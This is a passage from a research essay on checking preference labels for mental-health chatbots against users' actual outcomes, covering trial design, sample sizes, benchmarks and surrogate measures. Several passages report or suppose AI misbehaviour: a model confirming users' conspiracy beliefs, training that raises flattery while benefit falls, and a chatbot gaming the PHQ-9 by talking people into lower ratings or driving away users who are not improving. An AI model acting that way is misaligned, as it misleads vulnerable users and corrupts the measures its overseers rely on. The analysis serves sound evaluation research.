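But approval was above average in conversations where users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. Most of these users went on believing it, even when they had lost money or ended relationships over it. As far as they knew, they had nothing to regret, and waiting another month might only have made them more certain. Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same users would have rated a different response, and people choose whether to rate a response, so the pattern is only suggestive.

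Delayed ratings also need far more people. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment found a difference in quality ratings of about 0.33 standard deviations, and a test needs around 145 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. If a response's effect on how someone feels a week later is 0.05 standard deviations, a figure chosen for illustration, the same test needs about 6,300 people in each group, because other events that week add noise.

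Many of those people won't answer. Luettgau and colleagues lost few participants, but those participants had signed up for a study. Suppose that a chatbot helps 800 users and harms 200, and that half of those it helped answer a follow-up question but only a fifth of those it harmed do. The developer hears from 400 users who were helped and 40 who were harmed, and concludes that the chatbot harms 9% of users when it actually harms 20%. The developer also doesn't question the friends who stopped getting calls.

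A developer can still use regret as one-sided evidence. If many users later say they regret acting on a certain kind of response, that is a good reason to rate it lower. A lack of such reports doesn't show that the response helped, because the people it harmed may not have noticed.

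## How to check labels against outcomes

A preference label is right if the preferred response would have helped the person more than the rejected one. Developers can check this in three ways, and the slower checks give better evidence.

| Question | What the developer compares | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label predict the user's next reply? | Labels, and how users react to each response | Seconds |
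| Does it predict how the user fares later? | Labels, and symptoms or daily life some weeks on | Weeks |
| Does training on it help people? | Users randomly assigned to models trained on different labels | Months |

A label can pass the quick check and fail the slower ones. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which 45 students practised mindfulness with a specialised chatbot, a general one or a website. The tone of users' messages became much more positive with the specialised chatbot than with the general one (d = 0.99), but the groups differed less on broader questionnaires. With about 15 students in each group, the questionnaires could have missed a real benefit. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern with far more people. Their relationship-seeking versions lifted users' mood by 2.5 points more than the relationship-avoiding ones just after a conversation, but emotional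 health after a month was the same.

### Benchmarks and rewards that stop short

Most tests of labels for supportive AI don't check them against even a real user's next reply. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for reward models built from 118 courses of CBT, some real and some simulated, with six sessions each. The preferred response is always what the counsellor said in the original case. The rejected one comes from a language model instructed to add a subtle fault, based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients report. Three licensed CBT practitioners picked the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of a sample of 200 pairs. This agreement is high, but the rejected responses were deliberately made worse.

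Zhou and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score well on the benchmark are good at choosing among a chatbot's replies. The chatbot wrote 16 replies to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and a program measured how closely the chosen reply's wording matched the counsellor's. The reward models' rankings on this test and on the benchmark correlated at 0.70. However, in both rankings the counsellor's reply counts as the correct answer, so the correlation can't show whether that reply helped the client. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the wording measure doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

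The rewards used in training also don't measure outcomes in real clients. In *When Clients Stop Following*, the counselling model gains up to 1 point when the simulated client's emotion improves and loses up to 1 when it worsens, with a further reward for moving through the stages of counselling. The emotion score depends on the client's next reply, which a language model writes. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes a reward for fluent text, semantic similarity and predicting the right emotional stance. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* also relies on simulated patients, and lists symptom reduction among the things it did not assess.

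No published supportive chatbot seems to have been trained on real users' measured outcomes. Few studies even measure outcomes. Of the 55 papers on language models in mental health care that *It's Not Only Attention We Need* reviewed, four assessed effects on treatment, and only two of those included patients with a diagnosis.

### Which outcome to measure

The obvious outcome measures to use are the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7, a similar seven-question scale for anxiety scored from 0 to 21. Health services already use both, and there are agreed rules for what counts as a real change. In *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* (2023), Prasad, Chien and colleagues counted a client as reliably improved if their score fell by at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or at least 4 on the GAD-7, without a similar worsening on the other scale. Among about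 45,000 clients of an online CBT programme, 26% improved reliably on depression and 38% on anxiety.

Both scales cover the past two weeks, so a score taken a week after a conversation also reflects the week before it. They are also better suited to people who are ill. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister may start with a PHQ-9 score of 3, which can't fall by 6 points.

| Outcome | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
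|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Little room for change in users who are not ill |
| Functioning | How far mental health disrupts daily activities | Changes slowly, and depends on work and physical health |
| Help-seeking | Appointments made, calls to a helpline | Some users don't need either |
| Dependence | Sadness when conversations end, wish for more of them | Heavy use may mean that a user has nobody else |
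| The user's own goals | Progress on something the user chose at the start | Some users choose easy goals or harmful ones |

The wording of the questions also matters. In *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), a survey of users of the therapy app Ash, respondents compared their mental health with how it had been six months earlier. Their answers depend on memory, and people who have kept using an app probably want to think it helped. Asking people how they are now, and again in six months, avoids both problems.

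Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer on a form. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. People were twice as likely to do so after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version of the AI, where 15.8% of people felt worse afterwards, so a goodbye isn't always a sign of attachment.

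The choice of outcome can decide whether a system counts as a success. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to a well-being app called Flourish or to a waiting list for six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive feelings (d = 0.33 at week six), less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. Their depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. A developer would conclude that the app works if they measured loneliness, but that it doesn't if they used the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

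More data would not settle which of them is right. Suppose the person who has stopped answering their friends' calls uses one chatbot for a month, feels less depressed and now talks to it for two hours every night. After a month with another chatbot, they are as sad as before but have had dinner with a friend. To say which result is better, someone has to weigh relief, independence and friendship against each other. A psychiatrist, the user and the friend could reasonably weigh them differently, and the ranking of raters could change as a result. If clinicians' labels lead to milder symptoms and peers' labels lead to more contact with friends, then whose labels are better depends partly on what the chatbot is for.

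Developers should at least choose which outcomes to count openly, and before they see results. A trial that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of finding at least one effect even if none exists. Flourish's results are vulnerable to this because the trial used about a dozen measures, and most of its significant findings had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Two of the researchers also work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

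### Self-reports or clinicians' ratings

Either the user or a clinician also has to fill in the scale. Clinicians have traditionally seemed more objective, since users might exaggerate their improvement to please the researchers. In *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 91 randomised trials that used both kinds of measure, with 7,250 participants in total.

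Therapy looked slightly more effective in clinicians' ratings than in patients' own. The average effect was 0.87 standard deviations when clinicians rated and 0.75 when patients did, a difference of 0.12 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). The difference was 0.10 when the clinicians did not know who had received therapy and 0.20 when they did or might have. In trials of adults in general, rather than a specific group such as new mothers, there was no difference.

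Miguel and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, and results varied a lot between trials. Still, the evidence gives developers no reason to pay for clinical interviews just to avoid inflated self-reports. A phone questionnaire costs almost nothing, which makes trials with thousands of users practical. Self-reports are still a weak measure of things people may not notice about themselves, such as a growing false belief.

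### What trials of AI support have found

The best-known trial is still Therabot's. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) covers 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. Among users, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025), anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder symptoms by 19% (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*). These percentages describe change within the Therabot group. People tend to join a trial when they feel bad, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

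More trials followed in 2026, most of them larger. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) tested a chatbot called Kai on distressed university students. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared an app called Limbic Care with a digital workbook with the same CBT material. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT.

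| Trial | People | Compared with | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | Waiting list | Better |
| Shoshani | 995 | Waiting list | Better, by about 2 points |
| Shoshani | 995 | Group therapy | No clear difference |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | Waiting list | No clear difference |
| McFadyen and colleagues | 540 | CBT workbook | No clear difference |
| Kuta and colleagues | 185 | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | No clear difference |

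Kai did better on anxiety than on depression. HCPLive reports that 57.9% of its users with clinical anxiety no longer had it after the programme, against 14.4% with group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up and that symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not improve. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

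Therapy chatbots look more effective when compared with a waiting list than with another source of help. The Limbic Care trial is the most useful one for thinking about labels because it gave both groups the same content, one through an app and the other through a workbook. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but depression and anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups. A developer who had trained on engagement would have counted the app as a clear success. People who chose the app's guided therapy sessions had larger falls in anxiety, but they weren't assigned to those sessions and may have been more motivated from the start.

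Pooled results are similarly modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI, in which depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more than in comparison groups and anxiety did not fall significantly. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people beyond three months. Under a stricter statistical method, the result for depression could have been due to chance. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a larger effect on depression, 0.40, but almost none on anxiety. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that followed new and expectant mothers for a full year and found that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression.

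None of these trials compared models trained on different people's labels. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that experts fine-tuned Therabot, so its trial comes closest to testing expert training. But nobody built a version of Therabot with crowdworkers instead of experts, so the results can't show what the experts contributed. Clinicians also monitored Therabot's messages during the trial, a protection that an unsupervised chatbot would lack.

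The trials help with planning. If a chatbot improves depression by only 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations compared with little or no treatment, two versions of the same chatbot will probably differ by much less. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* pooled two comparisons between one conversational program and another. The interval around the estimate ran from −0.58 to 0.91, so there could be a large difference in either direction.

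### Training models on different raters' labels

A decisive trial would start with one base model and one set of response pairs, which clinicians, trained coders, lay raters, users and an AI judge would each label. The developer would train a separate copy on each group's labels, using the same number of labels and the same settings. Consenting users would be randomly assigned to the copies, and researchers would follow them for weeks or months. If the users of one copy fared better, the labels would be the likely reason.

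Such a trial would have an advantage over trials of psychotherapy, where patients know whether they are getting therapy. Because the chatbot would look the same in every group, neither the users nor the staff who collect the questionnaires would need to know whose labels it had learned from. Hopes and disappointments should therefore affect every group equally.

The main obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs this many people in each group:

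n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

| Difference (d) | People per group | If 35% drop out | If 35% drop out, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 600 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,420 | 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 9,660 | 5,600 |

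The last column applies if researchers adjust for how each person was likely to fare anyway. *A multilevel machine learning algorithm to predict session-by-session outcome* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.65 between the progress predicted from patients' intake data and their actual progress in CBT. Removing that predictable part would cut the unexplained variance, and therefore the required sample, by 42%. Outcomes may be harder to predict for chatbot users than for clinic patients, but adjusting for their first questionnaire score alone would still help.

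A difference of d = 0.1 is small for one person, about 0.6 of a point on the PHQ-9 if scores vary as much as they did among clients of the English therapy service described earlier. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still do a lot of good with an improvement that size, and could easily find enough people to test it on. Comparing five groups of raters involves ten possible pairs, so it requires a stricter significance threshold and more participants than comparing two. At d = 0.1, the comparison needs about 2,660 participants for each rater group, or 13,300 in total, before allowing for dropout.

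Kirk and colleagues ran a similar study, but varied the model's warmth directly instead of training on different labels. Of the 2,028 participants, 89% stayed for four weeks. Adjusting for participants' starting scores narrowed the estimated effect of warmth on emotional health to between −0.05 and 0.05 standard deviations. A trial of rater pools should therefore be practical for a large developer or a government institute.

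Two models trained on identical labels will differ a little, because training involves random choices. With only one model per group of raters, the trial could mistake chance for better judgment, so the developer should train several per group and divide the users among them. The groups will also agree on many pairs, which makes the models more alike and the differences smaller. Concentrating on disputed pairs would enlarge the differences, but the result would overstate how much the choice of rater matters for ordinary labels. The trial also needs a copy of the model with no preference training. Without one, it could rank the raters but not show whether any of their labels helped.

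### Scoring many raters from one experiment

Researchers can measure outcomes first and bring in raters afterwards. This requires fewer resources than a trial of trained models, which has to start again whenever someone proposes a new kind of rater. Researchers randomly assign users to different response styles, such as a chatbot that mostly asks questions and one that mostly suggests small steps, and measure how the users fare. Then they show raters pairs of responses in the two styles, without revealing the results, and score each rater by how often they preferred the style with better user outcomes.

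It makes sense to give more credit for choices that matter more. For any two styles, the benefit of following a rater instead of tossing a coin is

(share of choices for the first style − 0.5) × (outcome with the first style − outcome with the second)

Here is how a clinician and a lay rater might score, with invented numbers. Outcomes are in standard deviations.

| First style, compared with second | Difference in outcome | Clinician chooses first | Clinician's score | Lay rater chooses first | Lay rater's score |
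|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions, not suggests steps | −0.04 | 70% | −0.008 | 50% | 0 |
| Reframes, not endorses | +0.10 | 80% | +0.030 | 40% | −0.010 |
| Repeats that it is an AI, or doesn't | 0.00 | 90% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.022 | | −0.010 |

The clinician is wrong about questions but does better overall because they are right about endorsement, which matters more. The two disagree most about the AI reminder, but in this example it makes no difference which of them is right.

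Researchers could use the same outcomes to score labels from psychiatrists, peer supporters and future AI judges. They could also use those outcomes to fit the weights in a formula that combines separately scored features. Researchers can test several styles at once on one group of users. Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's warmth, the topic and its memory of past chats independently, so every participant provided evidence about all three.

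The number of styles limits how much researchers can learn about raters. A rater who labels 1,000 pairs that all contrast questions with suggestions has been tested only once on whether they know which approach works. With ten contrasts, someone who picks styles at random would get at least seven right 17% of the time. Researchers would need about 47 contrasts for an 80% chance of distinguishing a rater who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing. When two styles have nearly equal results, the trial may also rank the two in the wrong order. If the true difference is 0.03 and each group has 1,570 people, this happens about one time in five.

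The design could also be unfair to good clinicians. Suppose that suggestions work better on average, but questions work better for people who are severely depressed. A clinician who chooses questions only for those people would lose points for correct choices. Researchers could reduce this problem by estimating results separately for people with mild and severe symptoms, but they would need more users.

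Raters' scores will also depend on which outcome is used. Raters who like warm responses would score about zero on the emotional health results from Kirk and colleagues, but they would do badly on dependence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less.

### A good label can stop working after training

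A label that predicts outcomes among today's responses may stop predicting them once a developer trains a model on it. A similar problem arose in medicine. Patients who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. The irregular beats were a surrogate, or stand-in, for the risk of death, and suppressing them did not lower that risk.

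Preference labels are surrogates too. Suppose that raters reward benefit and flattery equally:

score = benefit + flattery

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its benefit to the user and its flattery. If the two vary independently and by the same amount in a model's ordinary responses, the score correlates with benefit at 0.71, which would be a very strong result in psychotherapy research. But flattery is easy to write, so training on the score might raise flattery by 4 units while lowering benefit by 1. The score would then rise by 3 even though users were worse off. The original correlation was correct, but it described the model's responses before training.

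A flawed reply is more likely to get the top score when the reward model compares more candidates. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the best reward model scored the counsellor's reply above a single flawed one 86% of the time, but above all four flawed replies in a set only 67% of the time. This is because each extra candidate is another chance to find a fault that the reward model scores highly, and a chatbot in training tries far more than four replies.

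A developer can also add too much of a good feature. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions of Kirk and colleagues' model more engaging than cold ones, but the most relationship-seeking version was less appealing than the moderate ones. A developer who saw results only for the cold and moderate versions would conclude that more warmth is always better.

The developer has to repeat the outcome check after training, with the new model's responses and new users. Anderson and colleagues want companies to rerun the same well-being tests after every major update, to see whether the model has become more approving or more withholding. Test conversations can catch such changes, but they can't show whether the labels still match how people fare. To find out, the developer could keep a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on the old model for a few weeks and compare their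 outcomes with those of users on the new one.

Early predictions could shorten the wait for outcomes. Prasad and colleagues trained a model on clients' questionnaire scores. After three reviews, about five weeks into a 13-week programme, it predicted with more than 87% accuracy who would reliably improve. Predicting that nobody would improve on depression is right 74% of the time, so the model adds less than its accuracy suggests. It could still give a developer an early warning, but using its predictions as a training reward would create another surrogate with the same risk.

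A chatbot could also learn to game the outcome measure. If it is trained to lower PHQ-9 scores, it could learn to talk people into rating their sadness lower, or to drive away people who aren't improving so that they never fill in the last questionnaire. It would help to keep some outcomes out of training, preferably ones the chatbot can't easily influence by talking, such as days off work.

### Harms too rare for a trial

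Trials are a poor way to find out about suicide attempts, psychotic episodes and other rare disasters. Suppose that 0.1% of users come to serious harm with one model and 0.2% with another. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes

7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

users in each group. If the rates were 1 and 2 in 100,000, it would take more than two million. Yet a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would matter enormously. Among the roughly 1.5 million people who may discuss suicidal plans or intent with ChatGPT each week, it would mean about 1,500 more people harmed.

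Ordinary trials also tend to leave out the people most at risk. McFadyen and colleagues responsibly excluded anyone who said they might harm themselves or others, so their finding of no difference in adverse events is weak evidence about users in crisis. Even if no one in a similar group of 322 people came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.9%.

Even in a bigger trial, researchers can't ethically assign distressed people to receive a response that experts have good reason to think encourages self-harm. Observing ordinary use is acceptable but hasn't produced good figures yet. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review listed 22 types of harm and concluded that it is still unclear how often several of the suspected causes, including sycophancy, occur.

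Outcome data therefore can't fully replace expert rules. Bentley and colleagues wrote theirs into VERA-MH, which checks, for example, whether a chatbot asks directly about suicidal thoughts. What clinicians know about suicide from other settings supports such a rule, and so do the stakes, since an unnecessary question does little harm but a missed suicide plan can lead to a death. These reasons support letting experts write the rules for emergencies, but they don't give experts special authority over labels for an ordinary conversation about loneliness.

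Researchers can still test part of a safety rule. Crises are too rare to measure, but false alarms are common, because most people who say something bleak are not in danger. If a chatbot gives all of them a helpline number and stops talking, some may not come back. A trial of a few thousand low-risk users could compare gentler and firmer ways of applying the same rule, and measure whether people stay in the conversation or look for help elsewhere.

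### Consent, privacy and dropout

To check labels against outcomes, researchers have to link what someone told a chatbot to how their mental health changed, and both records are very private. Prasad and colleagues had clients' consent to analyse their data, and they deleted all free text and demographic details first. That protected the clients, but labellers would need the text to judge individual responses.

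Randomising response styles avoids much of this conflict, because researchers need only each user's assigned style and questionnaire answers, and raters can label responses to invented messages. If the real text is essential, raters or software could score it in a secure system that releases only the scores. The minimal follow-ups that Anderson and colleagues propose would also limit the damage from a leak.

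Consent has to cover the random assignment as well as the questionnaires. People who turn to a chatbot in distress have a strong interest in knowing that the replies they receive are part of an experiment, even though companies routinely test different versions of a product without asking users. Participants also need a way to leave the experiment without losing access to support. Kirk and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and monitored participants throughout.

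People who agree to join a trial will differ from those who don't. Someone who is paranoid or deeply ashamed may be the least likely to sign up, so a trial of volunteers may miss the users for whom a bad label is most dangerous. Trial participants also use these products more than the public does. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* cites evidence that engagement with self-directed digital programmes is much lower in ordinary life than in trials. Cachia and colleagues told students to use Flourish at least twice a week, and a benefit that depends on such instructions may disappear without them.

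Dropout can make a worse model look better. Suppose two chatbots would each help half their users improve by 6 points and the other half not at all, for an average of 3. The first chatbot keeps everyone. The second is blunt with people who are struggling, which drives away half of those who aren't improving before the last questionnaire. The average improvement among its remaining users is 4 points. A developer who compared only the remaining users would prefer the labels used to train the second chatbot.

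Recruiting more users would make this wrong answer more precise without correcting it. Prasad and colleagues used early leavers' last available scores, which assumes that nothing changed after they left, but someone who quits because they feel worse may keep getting worse. It would be better to follow up with everyone who was randomly assigned, including those who stop using the chatbot, using a questionnaire short enough that they might answer it. Researchers can then calculate how badly the people who still don't reply would have to be doing to reverse the result. If one extra point on the PHQ-9 would be enough, the trial hasn't shown which labels were better.
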